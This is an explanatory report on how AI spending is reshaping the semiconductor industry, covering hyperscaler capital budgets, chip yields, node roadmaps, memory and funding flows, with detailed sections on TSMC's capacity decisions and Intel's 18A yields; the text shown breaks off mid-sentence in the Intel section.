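# How AI spending is changing chip manufacturing and chip design

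## How money becomes computing power

Modern artificial intelligence runs on specialised chips called AI accelerators, which do many thousands of multiplications and additions at once. Training a large language model and answering its users both take enormous numbers of these operations. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Demand for them has climbed steeply since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The four largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 on capital expenditure, which covers long-lived assets such as data centres, servers and factories. The total comes from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of what the companies tell their investors.

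AI spending has affected the chip industry unevenly, as eight cases show: the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, its American rival Intel, Samsung's Texas plant together with Elon Musk's Terafab project, advanced packaging, high-bandwidth memory, the start-up Cerebras, chips that do little except run language models, and the lithography machines that all the others depend on. Following any of these cases requires a rough understanding of how a chip is designed and made, and how money gets from a cloud company to a factory.

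### From a design to a data centre

Nvidia designs its newest accelerator, Rubin, but owns no factory that could make it. According to *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, design begins with high-level requirements. Engineers turn these into a detailed abstract model of the circuit's logic, and electronic design automation software translates the model into a blueprint of the physical circuit. Cloud companies also design accelerators, usually with help. Google works with Broadcom on its TPUs, and Amazon's Annapurna Labs has support from Marvell and Alchip, according to the research group Epoch AI.

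The blueprint goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs, which for Rubin is TSMC. TSMC's factories, or fabs, start with wafers, polished discs of silicon 300 mm across, and build up the circuit in layers over several months. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light on to a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then etch the pattern into the surface or lay down new material. The finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light.

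A lithography machine prints a wafer one rectangle at a time, and the largest rectangle it can print is about 800 mm². This maximum, called the reticle limit, caps the size of an ordinary die, the piece of silicon cut from the finished wafer. Nvidia's Rubin GPU uses two dies, each close to this limit. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* reports that each die is around 800 mm² and that together they contain 336 billion transistors, the microscopic switches that do the chip's work.

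The processor dies need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make by stacking memory dies. TSMC then uses a process it calls CoWoS to place the processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on a silicon interposer, a thin slice of silicon with dense wiring. Joining dies this closely is called advanced packaging. The interposer sits on a substrate, in effect a very fine circuit board, from suppliers such as Ibiden and Unimicron. Foxconn and others build the finished packages into servers for data centres. Based on NVIDIA's specifications, a 100-megawatt site holds about 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2.5 kilowatts per GPU including its share of the site's other power use. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which tracks them through satellite images and permits.

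Few firms can do each of these steps. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured this concentration with the index that antitrust authorities use, which sums the squares of firms' market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. HBM, with three suppliers, scored 4,174. Advanced packaging, where one firm does close to ninety percent of the work, scored 8,100, and leading-edge lithography scored 10,000. An accelerator needs all of these inputs, so more spending increases accelerator production only as fast as the scarcest input allows.

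### Why large dies fail more often

Some of the dies on every wafer do not work. A stray particle or a badly printed line can ruin a circuit, and yield is the share of dies that escape. The simplest model of it is

Y = exp(−A × D)

where Y is yield, A is the area of the die and D is the defect density, the average number of fatal flaws per square centimetre of wafer. If flaws land at random, a die of area A collects A × D of them on average, and the chance that it collects none is exp(−A × D).

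Suppose D is 0.1, or one fatal flaw in every 10 cm². A die of 1 cm² then has a yield of exp(−0.1), about 90%. A die of 8 cm², close to the size of Rubin's, has a yield of exp(−0.8), about 45%. Roughly 65 dies of that size fit on a wafer, so the fab gets about 29 good ones. If its engineers reduce D to 0.05, yield rises to 67% and the same wafer gives about 44 good dies, about 50% more from the same building and machines.

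The formula also explains why Rubin has two dies. A single die of 16 cm², if a machine could print one, would have a yield of 20% at D = 0.1. Splitting the same area into two dies and testing them before packaging wastes much less silicon. Real accelerators have somewhat higher yields than the formula predicts, because flaws tend to cluster, which leaves more dies clean, and because chip companies add spare circuits or sell dies with the faulty parts switched off.

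### What a new node brings

A node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Names such as N3, N2, 18A and A14 are labels, and no part of a "2 nm" transistor has to measure 2 nanometres. Semiconductor Engineering's *Why Move To 2nm?* calls the term marketing. Features still get smaller from one node to the next, but two recent structural changes have mattered as much as the shrinking.

A transistor has a channel through which current flows and a gate that turns the current on or off. As channels get shorter, the gate controls them less well, and current leaks through when the transistor is off. For over a decade, manufacturers dealt with this by standing the channel up as a fin, with the gate on three sides. In a nanosheet transistor, the channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each one. TSMC's N2 process, in volume production since 2025, uses nanosheet transistors.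 In Semiconductor Engineering's *Challenges In Scaling Chips To 2nm And Below*, David Fried of the toolmaker Lam Research called the step from fins to nanosheets "an order of magnitude more complex" than the transition before it.

The other change is to the wiring. A conventional chip has all its wires above the transistors, where the thick lines that bring in power compete for space with the fine ones that carry signals. Backside power delivery brings power in through the back of the wafer, which frees the front for signals and cuts the voltage lost along the way. Intel already uses it in its Panther Lake processors, made on the 18A node, and TSMC plans to follow with A16 in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to Wccftech.

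TSMC publishes the improvement it expects from each node over an earlier one:

| Step | Speed | Power | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| N16 to N7 | up to 30% faster | 55% less | 3 times (logic) |
| N3E to N2P | 18% faster | 36% less | 1.2 times (logic), 1.15 times (whole chip) |
| N2P to A16 | 8–10% faster | 15–20% less | up to 1.1 times (whole chip) |
| N2 to A14 | up to 15% faster | up to 30% less | more than 1.2 times (logic) |

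For N2P and A14, a designer can take either the extra speed at the same power or the power saving at the same speed, or some of each. The first row somewhat overstates past progress because it covers two steps, as TSMC had a 10 nm node between N16 and N7. The figures are TSMC's own, but Abhijeet Chakraborty of the design-software company Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that customers moving from 3 nm to 2 nm should expect chips about 10% to 15% faster, with 20% to 30% lower power and around 15% more transistors in the same area. He added that yield and manufacturing problems can keep them from getting even that.

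The gains are this small for three reasons. The first is heat. More transistors in the same space give off more of it, and past some point the chip has to slow down or get more expensive cooling. The second is that some circuits, especially on-chip memory, have nearly stopped shrinking. The third, and perhaps the most important for a buyer of accelerators, is cost. Each new node used to cut the cost of a transistor by about 30%. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports that Milind Shah of Google found this stopped at the 28 nm node, which TSMC put into mass production in 2012. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, still found a small saving at N3, which offers about 56% more density for wafers that cost about 35% more, making each transistor some 15% cheaper at best. It called that the weakest improvement from a major node in more than fifty years. The power saving has held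 up best, and it is worth a lot to a company whose data centre has a fixed supply of electricity.

### Two kinds of memory

Accelerators spend much of their time and energy fetching data, so the kind of memory they use matters nearly as much as the node. SRAM is fast and sits on the processor die, but each bit takes six transistors. DRAM is far more compact because it stores each bit as charge on a capacitor, with one transistor to control it. DRAM is made with a different process from logic, so it normally comes on separate dies from separate factories. HBM is DRAM that is stacked and placed close to the processor.

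Moving data over longer distances takes more energy and gives less bandwidth. According to *The Future of Memory* (Dayo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), moving one bit takes about 5 femtojoules within a die, about 2,000 from an HBM stack and about 10,000 from ordinary DRAM across a circuit board. Bandwidth per chip falls from 131 terabytes a second within a die to 1.2 from HBM and 0.1 from ordinary DRAM.

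A die is too small to hold everything in SRAM, which would otherwise be the natural choice. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* gives TSMC's N2 a density of 38 megabits per square millimetre, so an 800 mm² die holding only SRAM would store about 3.8 gigabytes. NVIDIA's figures for its 100-megawatt site work out at about 300 gigabytes of HBM for each Rubin GPU. Several of the start-ups among the eight cases bet on SRAM anyway, and this difference in capacity is the main problem they have to work around.

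Neither SRAM nor DRAM gets cheaper the way it used to. When TSMC moved from N5 to N3, logic became 1.6 to 1.7 times denser while the SRAM cell shrank by only about 5%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm Node*. N2 made up some of that shortfall. SRAM cells are hard to shrink because the two inverters inside each cell must match closely, and manufacturers cannot make them match well enough at near-atomic dimensions, according to Dayo and colleagues. New DRAM nodes still shrink the cell, but the cost per byte has been flat for more than a decade because tall, narrow capacitors are expensive to etch.

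### How the money travels

Amazon accounts for the largest part of the 2026 total, at about $220 billion. Alphabet expects to spend $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion. In January, the four companies had indicated a combined total of more than $640 billion. *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, from the fund manager Vanguard, shows spending rising from $154 billion in 2023 to $241 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026, the last figure being slightly higher than Fitzgerald's. It is unclear whether this spending can last, as three of the four companies spent more cash than they took in during the third quarter.

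Only part of this spending buys chips. Alphabet says that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, and the rest on data centres. Part of the increase in spending also comes from higher prices. Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of a $190 billion outlook for its fiscal year to higher component prices, and Meta raised its range by $10 billion for the same reason, as Epoch AI notes. This fits poorly with Akimitsu's argument that a price rise in one upstream input barely changes the cost of the final product, so the real danger is losing the input altogether. That seems right for most inputs, but memory has become expensive enough to be an exception.

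The simplest way for money to reach a chipmaker is through an order. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the three months to late October 2026, of which the largest cloud companies supplied $60.1 billion. Its gross margin was 74.8%, so the wafers, memory, packaging and other costs of the goods it sold came to about 25 cents per dollar of revenue. A cloud company can double its spending on accelerators without doubling the money that reaches the factories.

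Nvidia also signs long contracts with its own suppliers. Its commitments to buy supplies and capacity rose from $50.3 billion in October 2025 to $95.2 billion in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and had reached $390 billion by October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports that $69 billion of this is due by late January 2027, $203 billion in the following fiscal year, $92 billion in the one after that and $26 billion later. Multiyear purchases of memory made up most of the latest increase. Suppliers fear building a factory and then seeing demand disappear, as memory makers have several times. A buyer that commits for years takes on some of that risk.

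Prepayments go further than this because the supplier gets cash before it has anything to deliver. Nvidia has promised the packaging company Amkor nearly $3 billion, including prepayments, for capacity in Arizona and South Korea, and is putting billions more into packaging lines at the Taiwanese firm SPIL, according to Trend's *NVIDIA expands manufacturing with Amkor, Foxconn, Kinsus, Samsung, SPIL, TSMC*. SPIL's additional capacity should be available by mid-2029. The substrate maker Kinsus, under a similar agreement, aims to finish its expansion in the third quarter of 2028. Money committed in 2026 therefore mostly buys output two or three years later, and until then a reservation only determines who gets the existing output.

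Equity investment is the last route and the hardest to interpret. Nvidia has invested directly in a manufacturer by buying shares in Intel. More often, companies invest in their customers. Deloitte describes chip and cloud companies that invest billions in AI start-ups, which then buy the investors' hardware and services. Some analysts call this circular financing. To the extent that it happens, a chip seller's revenue overstates demand from outside the industry.

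Governments also fund chip factories, but with other aims. The American CHIPS and Science Act offered $39 billion in manufacturing incentives, plus a tax credit, to bring them to the United States. It became law in August 2022, some months before ChatGPT appeared, and was motivated by concerns about security and dependence on Asia. The US government has since also taken a stake in Intel. A subsidy, an AI customer's contract and the owner's profits may all help fund a single fab, so it is easy to credit the AI boom with a building that a government had already agreed to support.

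### More chips and better chips

The computing power available to AI depends on how many working accelerators exist and how much each can do. Money can increase both, but in very different ways. Companies can make more chips by building fabs and packaging lines, buying tools, improving yield, or shifting capacity from phone and car chips. Making each chip better requires a new node, faster memory, denser packaging or a cleverer design, and much of that depends on research that began years before.

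Chip revenue doesn't reliably show how many chips or wafers the industry makes. Deloitte reports that global chip sales rose 22% in 2025, while shipments of silicon wafers rose about 5.4%. It expects AI chips to bring in roughly half of the industry's revenue in 2026 from fewer than 20 million units. (Deloitte puts that at about 0.2% of all chips, but 20 million out of its own total of 1.05 trillion is nearer 0.002%.) Manufacturing capacity is also growing much more slowly than spending. TelecomLead's *AI powers investment boom in advanced semiconductor manufacturing* reports a 2025 forecast by the industry association SEMI that capacity at 7 nm and below would grow from 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 1.4 million in 2028, or about 13% a year. In the same forecast, capacity at 2 nm and below rises from under 200,000 wafers a month in 2025 to over 500,000 in 2028, so much of the growth is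 at the newest nodes.

Doubling computing power by buying twice as many identical accelerators takes twice the electricity and floor space and costs roughly twice as much, while accelerators that are twice as efficient provide the same increase at the existing site. In practice, it is hard to separate the effect of more silicon from that of better technology, because the amount of silicon in a "chip" varies. Rubin outperforms a single-die accelerator partly because it contains more silicon, but a chip-to-chip comparison would attribute the whole gain to better technology. Comparisons per dollar, per watt or per square centimetre of silicon are safer.

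Three questions therefore apply to each of the eight cases.

1. Did AI money cause the change? Rival explanations are a government subsidy, a plan that predates the boom, and the ordinary rhythm of the industry, in which a new node arrives every two or three years anyway. The useful evidence is when a company took a decision and who agreed to pay.

2. Did output rise? The measures are wafers, working dies, packages and gigabytes, since revenue can rise on price alone. It also matters whether the extra AI chips came from new capacity or from capacity that other customers lost.

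3. Did better technology arrive earlier than it would have otherwise? This is the hardest to answer, as nobody can observe the last few years without an AI boom in them. The best substitute is usually a schedule that a company published before the boom, set against the date on which the technology reached volume production. Even a match between the two proves less than it seems to, because without the money the schedule might have slipped.

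## TSMC: record spending and the pace of new nodes

TSMC makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to Boston 25 News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* (2026), so most of the AI money that reaches leading-edge fabs goes to TSMC. The company has roughly doubled its capital spending in two years, but its dates for new nodes have barely changed in that time, and one has been delayed.

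### The budget

TSMC spent $29.8 billion on capital expenditure in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025. For 2026 it first planned $52 billion to $56 billion, according to the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). In July it raised the range to $60 billion to $64 billion, according to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). About 70% to 80% of the 2026 budget goes to advanced nodes and about 10% to specialty processes. The remaining 10% to 20% pays for advanced packaging, testing, the patterned masks used in lithography, and other items.

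TSMC may not spend its full 2026 budget. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* puts its spending for the first nine months at $40.64 billion. To reach even $60 billion, TSMC would have to spend more than $19 billion in the fourth quarter, up from $13.8 billion in the third.

AI demand is the main reason for the increase. When an analyst asked in July what was driving it, C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said, "It's all AI related, everything." The sales figures support this. High-performance computing, which includes AI accelerators and other powerful processors, rose from 58% of TSMC's revenue in 2025 to 68% in the third quarter of 2026, while smartphones' share fell from 29% to 21%. TSMC pays for its fabs mostly out of its own earnings. In 2025 its operations generated NT$2.3 trillion of cash, and it spent NT$1.3 trillion of that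 on capital expenditure. AI money therefore reaches TSMC mainly through ordinary sales, and the company has less need for the prepayments that Nvidia makes to smaller suppliers.

Some of the extra spending does not increase output. One of the two reasons Wei gave for the July increase was that toolmakers had raised their prices. New nodes also need more equipment for each wafer. TSMC told investors in January that the same monthly capacity costs substantially more to build at N2 than at N3, and will cost still more at A14.

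TSMC plans 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan over the next several years and another five or six abroad. In July it also added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona, bringing the total there to $265 billion. Wei said the addition would probably pay for four or more fabs, including packaging plants, but he gave no dates because the schedule depends on the market. The $265 billion is therefore better read as a plan that TSMC can slow down than as a budget. It also partly reflects politics. TSMC says it builds abroad where customers want it to and where governments offer enough support, so AI demand explains the pace of building in Arizona better than the choice of location.

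### Adding to a node that had reached its target

N3 entered volume production in late 2022. TSMC had normally built each node up to a target capacity, then stopped and put new money into the next one. In April 2026 Wei announced an exception for N3, according to TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

The habit made sense when customers moved on quickly. Sunny Lin, an analyst at UBS, pointed out in January that a node's revenue used to peak in its second or third year of mass production. A fab takes two to three years to build, so one that TSMC began after reaching its target would have opened just as the best customers were leaving. Now a node can bring in more revenue in its fourth or fifth year than before, which Wei attributes to second and third waves of customers. AI companies are the most important late customers for N3, which TSMC uses for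 Nvidia's Rubin. They can't simply switch to N2 because, according to Wei, a customer needs two or three years to learn a new process well enough to design a complex chip for it.

In April, TSMC planned three additional N3 fabs. One in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, should start volume production in the first half of 2027, followed by its second fab in Arizona later that year and its second fab in Japan in 2028. Two of the three are abroad partly because TSMC reserves land in Taiwan for its newest node, whose early production has to stay close to the research engineers. These fabs were not enough, and in October Wei announced another N3 fab in Tainan for the first half of 2028, according to the Chinese transcript of that month's earnings call in *台积电法说会* (张, 2026).

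None of these fabs can relieve a shortage in 2026. Wei said in January that 2026 capital spending would add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027, with the large increase coming in 2028 and 2029. Until then, TSMC has to get more output from the fabs it already runs, for example by converting N5 equipment to N3.

Converting an N5 line to N3 is quicker than building a new fab because most of the slow work is already done. The line has a shell, a clean room, supplies of power and very pure water, and many machines that engineers have installed and tuned. N5 and N3 both use fin transistors and EUV lithography, so much of the equipment works for either node, and the staff already know how to use it. Engineers still have to add or replace some machines and prove that the new process works on the line.

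When TSMC converts machines from N5 to N3, it gains fewer N3 wafers than the N5 wafers it loses, because each N3 wafer takes more processing steps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation before Rubin, use a version of N5, so some of the gain in new accelerators is offset by a loss of older ones. To make room for leading-edge work, TSMC is also winding down two old fabs that process smaller wafers. Wei says the company has enough capacity elsewhere to supply those fabs' customers.

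TSMC's N3 output has still risen, reaching as many as 175,000 wafers a month by June 2026, a new high, according to Sohail (2026), in *TSMC's 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers*. N3 revenue has also grown, though prices have risen too. Between the first and third quarters of 2026, N3 rose from 25% to 33% of wafer revenue, while N5 fell from 36% to 28%. Total revenue grew by 30% over the same period. Applying the shares to total revenue gives a rough estimate of N3 revenue rising from $9 billion to $15 billion, with N5 level at about $13 billion. One analyst estimated that TSMC's average wafer price, including the shift towards more expensive nodes, had been rising by about 20% a year. At that rate, price could account for only a small part of N3's 70% rise in two quarters, so most of the growth must have come from additional wafers.

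N2 grew from a smaller base, supplying 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter and 8% in the third. TSMC expects annual capacity for the N2 family to more than double in 2027, as Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports.

### The calendar of new nodes

TSMC's schedule for the nodes themselves looks much calmer than its construction plans. The gains below are the company's own.

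| Node | Volume production | Stated gain |
|---|---|---|
| N2 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | First node with nanosheet transistors; the improved N2P version is 18% faster or uses 36% less power than N3E |
| A16 | First planned for second half of 2026, now expected in 2027 | 8–10% faster or 15–20% less power than N2P, and up to 10% denser |
| A14 | 2028 | 10–15% faster or 25–30% less power than N2, and close to 20% denser |
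| A13 | 2029 | About 6% less area than A14 |
| A12 | 2029 | Adds backside power delivery to A14 |

A14 is the only full step after N2. It uses a second generation of nanosheet transistors, and TSMC plans to begin risk production, the low-volume manufacturing before a node qualifies for volume production, in 2027. By July, test circuits had reached close to 90% of the intended transistor performance, and a 256-megabit SRAM test chip had a yield close to 90%. Both results suggest that A14 is on schedule.

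A13 is a smaller change that shrinks the whole A14 pattern to 97% of its width and height, which saves about 6% in area. The design rules stay compatible, so a customer can move an A14 chip to A13 without redesigning it from scratch. TSMC (2026) announced A13 and A12 in April, together with N2U, a refinement of N2 for 2028 that offers 3–4% more speed or 8–10% less power than N2P. Neither A13 nor A12 needs High-NA EUV, the newer, higher-resolution form of EUV lithography.

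These gains are modest compared with the building programme. Going from N2 to A14 takes between two and three years and adds close to 20% to density, or roughly 6% to 8% a year, while annual N2 capacity should more than double in 2027 alone. For the next few years, TSMC will add far more to the world's computing power by making more wafers than by fitting more transistors on each one. For data centres that are short of electricity, the 25–30% power saving matters more than the density gain.

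The strongest evidence that AI customers changed TSMC's plans comes from its A16 node. A16 adds backside power delivery to N2P, which suits large chips that draw a lot of current. When TSMC announced A16 in April 2024, Kevin Zhang, a senior vice-president, said that demand from AI chip firms had made the company develop it faster than expected. South China Morning Post's *TSMC says 'A16' tech to arrive in 2026* reported his remark and a production date in the second half of 2026. In January 2026, Wei said volume production was still on track for that date.

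Three months later, in April, TrendForce's *TSMC Latest Roadmap* (2026) reported that TSMC now expected volume production in 2027. In June, DIGITIMES's *TSMC A16 takes center stage at VLSI 2026* (2026) still gave the fourth quarter of 2026 as the target. TSMC's own explanation partly reconciles these accounts. 周 (2026), in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*, reports that the process will be ready for production in the second half of 2026, while the growth in volume depends on when customers launch their products.

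This is plausible, because A16 has few buyers. Nvidia will be the first, with volume production in 2027, and Apple will skip A16 and go straight to A14, according to TweakTown's *TSMC's first customer for next-gen A16 process is NVIDIA*. TSMC has no reason to fill a line months before its main customer wants the chips. Wei also said in October that scarce electricity would not push more customers towards backside power, since some AI accelerators may need it and phones do not. Still, outsiders can't easily tell whether a customer's schedule or a technical problem caused the delay, and in January the company had promised volume production in 2026, not just readiness for it. AI demand may have sped up the engineering, but large numbers of A16 chips will arrive later than TSMC first planned.

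### Five to seven years

On the July call, Wei said that developing a new technology such as A14, building capacity for it and ramping it up now takes five to seven years, with "no shortcuts." If he is right, the AI boom is too recent to have produced a new node from scratch.

Wei's other remarks make a total of five to seven years believable. He has said that TSMC needs two to three years to build a fab and another one to two to bring it up to full output. Customers spend two or three years designing a chip for a new process, then a year or two more getting it into volume production. Many of these stages overlap, but research on the transistors has to start before any of them. Wei also had a commercial reason to stress the long lead time, since it gives customers a reason to stay with TSMC. In July he borrowed a customer's comparison and said that choosing a foundry is not like buying milk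 from 7-Eleven. Analysts had been asking about Samsung, Intel and Elon Musk's Terafab, and in April he had used the same "no shortcuts" line to explain why rivals could not catch up quickly.

Counting back from A14's planned production date of 2028 puts the start of its development between 2021 and 2023, before the AI boom or in its first months. A node that TSMC began in response to ChatGPT, say in early 2023, would reach volume production between 2028 and 2030. N2 is a firmer test, because in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared, TSMC said N2 would enter production in 2025, and it did, in the last quarter. The interval between nodes has not shortened either. N3 reached volume production in late 2022, N2 three years later, and A14 should follow in 2028. N2 might have slipped without AI money, but nothing in the record shows that AI money brought it forward.

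The second fab in Arizona is the clearest example of a schedule change. In January TSMC brought its start forward to the second half of 2027, and in October it narrowed this to the third quarter, slightly ahead of plan. Wei attributed the change to strong demand from American AI customers.

By then, however, TSMC had finished the building and had only to move in and install the machines. The fab will run N3, which TSMC has operated for years in Taiwan. The first Arizona fab had been in volume production since late 2024, with yields that Wei described as almost equal to Taiwan's. When TSMC announced the second fab in December 2022, it planned to start production in 2026, but in January 2024 it delayed the start to 2027 or 2028. AI demand led TSMC to recover some of the lost time, but the fab will still open later than first planned.

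The new fabs in Tainan look faster. TSMC announced the first in April 2026, due in the first half of 2027, and the next in October 2026, due in the first half of 2028. Those intervals are much shorter than the two to three years Wei says it takes to build a fab. Most likely TSMC had begun the work, or had a suitable building, before it told investors, but a company with plenty of orders for a proven process may also be able to speed up the last stages.

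Both examples fit the five to seven years, which include developing the technology. More money can get a finished process running in another building sooner. TSMC announced A14 in 2025 for 2028 and has kept that date, although the company's budget has since grown by half.

### Whether TSMC built too little

By 2026 TSMC's customers were complaining openly about its limited capacity. Natarajan Ramachandran, a director of product marketing at the chip designer Broadcom, said that he would once have called TSMC's capacity effectively infinite, but that the company was now hitting its limits and had become a bottleneck (Jacobs, 2026, *Broadcom sounds the alarm*). Sources told The Information that TSMC had turned down requests from both Nvidia and Broadcom for more AI chips (Maruccia, *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom*). Musk, who buys from TSMC and wants to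 build his own fabs, has talked of a "chip wall". In January Wei said cloud companies had privately told him that silicon from TSMC was the bottleneck and that he didn't need to worry about their power supply, which they had planned five or six years earlier.

The shortage has also led to arguments about who gets the wafers. In *TSMC's 3nm capacity is now reserved for its biggest customers only*, Maruccia relays a DigiTimes report that much of the N3 capacity goes to Apple and Nvidia, while Broadcom struggles to get enough and other firms look for alternatives. Wei denied in April that TSMC favours some customers over others.

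TSMC's past spending is the critics' best evidence. The company told investors in January that it had spent $167 billion over five years, including $101 billion in the last three. Subtracting the known figures for 2024 and 2025 leaves about $30 billion for 2023, compared with an average of $33 billion a year for 2021 and 2022. In both 2023 and 2024, the first two years after ChatGPT's release, TSMC spent slightly less than its 2021–2022 average. New spending takes two or three years to produce wafers, so the 2026 shortage follows fairly directly from those decisions.

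TSMC's record capital budget for 2026 is only slightly larger as a share of revenue than its spending in the previous two years. The company expects revenue to grow by about 44% this year, which would bring it to about $176 billion. Capital expenditure would then be 34% to 36% of revenue, compared with about 33% in both 2024 and 2025. TSMC also has the cash to spend more. Its cash and marketable securities rose from $98 billion at the end of 2025 to about $126 billion at the end of September 2026, while customers were asking for more than it could make.

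Wei defends the spending by arguing that fabs outlast booms. He told analysts in January that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that spending $52 billion to $56 billion carelessly would be "a big disaster". Equipment ordered in 2026 will mostly start work in 2028 or 2029, and TSMC depreciates its tools over about five years, so the company is betting that demand will last into the early 2030s. TSMC has misjudged demand before. In 2021 it planned to spend $100 billion over three years, but the pandemic surge in electronics orders faded, leaving it with idle lines and shrinking margins.

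TSMC therefore doesn't rely on its customers' forecasts alone. Wei said in July that he believed each customer was telling the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". He attributed the excess in their combined forecasts to ambitious chief executives. Double counting probably adds to it, since two chip designers hoping for the same cloud company's order may both ask TSMC for the wafers. Wei therefore also checks with the cloud companies that buy from the chip designers. He spent three or four months before the January call asking them what AI had done for their business and looking into their finances. By July TSMC was checking the buildings, locations and racks of AI data centres to make sure its chips would not sit in a warehouse. In October Wei said that TSMC had sent teams to inspect construction and power supply at data centres in the United States, and that the results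 were good.

These checks are sensible and guard well against chips piling up unused in 2027, but they offer less protection against a fall in demand in 2031. A half-built data centre with a grid connection shows that a cloud company has committed money, and Wei's other evidence, that AI was improving the cloud companies' own results, covers only the present. Wei admitted in January that he did not know whether the industry could have several good years in a row.

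TSMC also loses less from a shortage than its customers do. If it builds too much, it pays for the idle fab, but if it builds too little, its lines stay full and most of the customers it turns away can't get chips as good elsewhere. Its gross margin rose from 59.9% in 2025 to 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026. Huang credits full fabs and higher productivity for much of the recent improvement and says price increases have only covered inflation. Wei says he could charge far more but doesn't, to keep his customers in business. That may be true, but TSMC will still tend to build less than its customers would like, even if it forecasts demand perfectly.

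Competition is the main check on this. In April Wei insisted that TSMC planned its capacity around customers, not rivals. In July he said that it always considered the competition, and in October that he had no intention of leaving business to others. By then TSMC was evaluating sites in Texas and talking to Musk about a role in Terafab. It has given no spending figure for 2027, but 张 reports forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs, $90 billion from UBS and an average of $75 billion from analysts surveyed by Bloomberg. On Wei's timetable, most of the wafers from that spending would arrive in 2029 and 2030.

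## Intel: the attempted recovery of a failing manufacturer

TSMC's customers put up with its shortages partly because Intel could not offer a good alternative. Intel led the world in chip manufacturing for decades, mostly making processors of its own design, but lost the lead in the second half of the 2010s. Its 10 nm process, first due around 2016, reached volume production only in 2019, a year after TSMC's comparable 7 nm process. Meanwhile, Intel kept selling refinements of its 14 nm node. Intel had money in that decade, but it spent $82 billion on share buybacks. Euronext's *Intel raises 20 billion upsized share sale* quotes Russ Mould of the investment platform AJ Bell, who blames the buybacks for much of the damage to Intel's balance sheet.

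Pat Gelsinger, who became chief executive in 2021, planned to spend more than $100 billion on fabs, open them to other companies' designs and complete five nodes in four years. The last of the five, 18A, introduced nanosheet transistors and backside power delivery together. This was riskier than TSMC's approach of introducing nanosheet transistors with N2 and backside power delivery with A16. Intel consulted outside customers while defining the next node, 14A, in the hope that they would place orders.

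Intel's capital expenditure from 2021 to 2025 was well over $100 billion, according to *Intel's Leading-Edge Buildout Showcases What It Takes* by Moor Insights & Strategy, which counts Intel among its clients. *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reports that Intel cancelled fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity. Lip-Bu Tan became chief executive in March 2025.

### From "horrible" to 70%

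Intel has not published a series of yields for 18A, so the only record is what its executives have said. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* quotes Tan calling the yield he inherited in March 2025 "horrible". Intel still started volume production in the second half of that year, making the main processor dies ("compute tiles") for its Panther Lake laptop chips.

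In October 2025 Intel's chief financial officer, David Zinsner, called yields "adequate to address the supply", according to The Next Platform's *Fixing Intel Foundry is like stopping tripping down the stairs* (2025). He did not expect them to support healthy profit margins until about the end of 2026. Tan said in Intel's *1Q2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that by April 2026 yields were ahead of the company's internal projections. In early July, *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* (Shilov, 2026) relayed a report that Intel had fixed large differences in yield between wafers, and that output had reached up to 15,000 wafers a month "at both sites". Even if that means 15,000 at each site, the total is under a fifth of TSMC's N3 output. On 18 November 2026 Tan told a conference in Austin that the yield was 70%.

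Intel's accounts give some support to the trend. Intel (2026) reported in July that 18A output had grown by more than 50% in a quarter, to about 25% above target, and that the cost of its main Panther Lake version had fallen by roughly half since January. A wafer costs about the same to process however many of its dies work, so the cost of each good die falls as yield rises. If yield alone explained the saving, yield would have doubled in about six months. Intel also credits faster processing and larger volumes, so yield probably rose by less than that. These costs affect the margins that Intel reports to investors, so they are better evidence than a remark made on stage.

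Yields on a new node normally rise as engineers process more wafers and find and remove the causes of flaws. Tom's Hardware calls 70% roughly what one would expect at this stage, and the timing fits the forecast Zinsner made a year earlier, so none of this shows an unusually fast recovery.

### What 70% may mean

Tan did not say what he counted as a working die. Functional yield is the share of dies that pass basic electrical tests. Parametric yield is the share that also meet the design's speed and power targets. A company can also count every die it can sell, including slower ones and those with faulty parts switched off. Tom's Hardware considers functional yield the most likely meaning. If so, the share of tiles good enough for Intel's most expensive laptop processors could be well below 70%, and the company's profits depend heavily on that share.

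He also gave no die size, which matters even more to a company thinking of making an accelerator on 18A. With the formula Y = exp(−A × D), a yield figure gives the defect density D only if the area A is known. Suppose the 70% refers to a tile of 1 cm². Then

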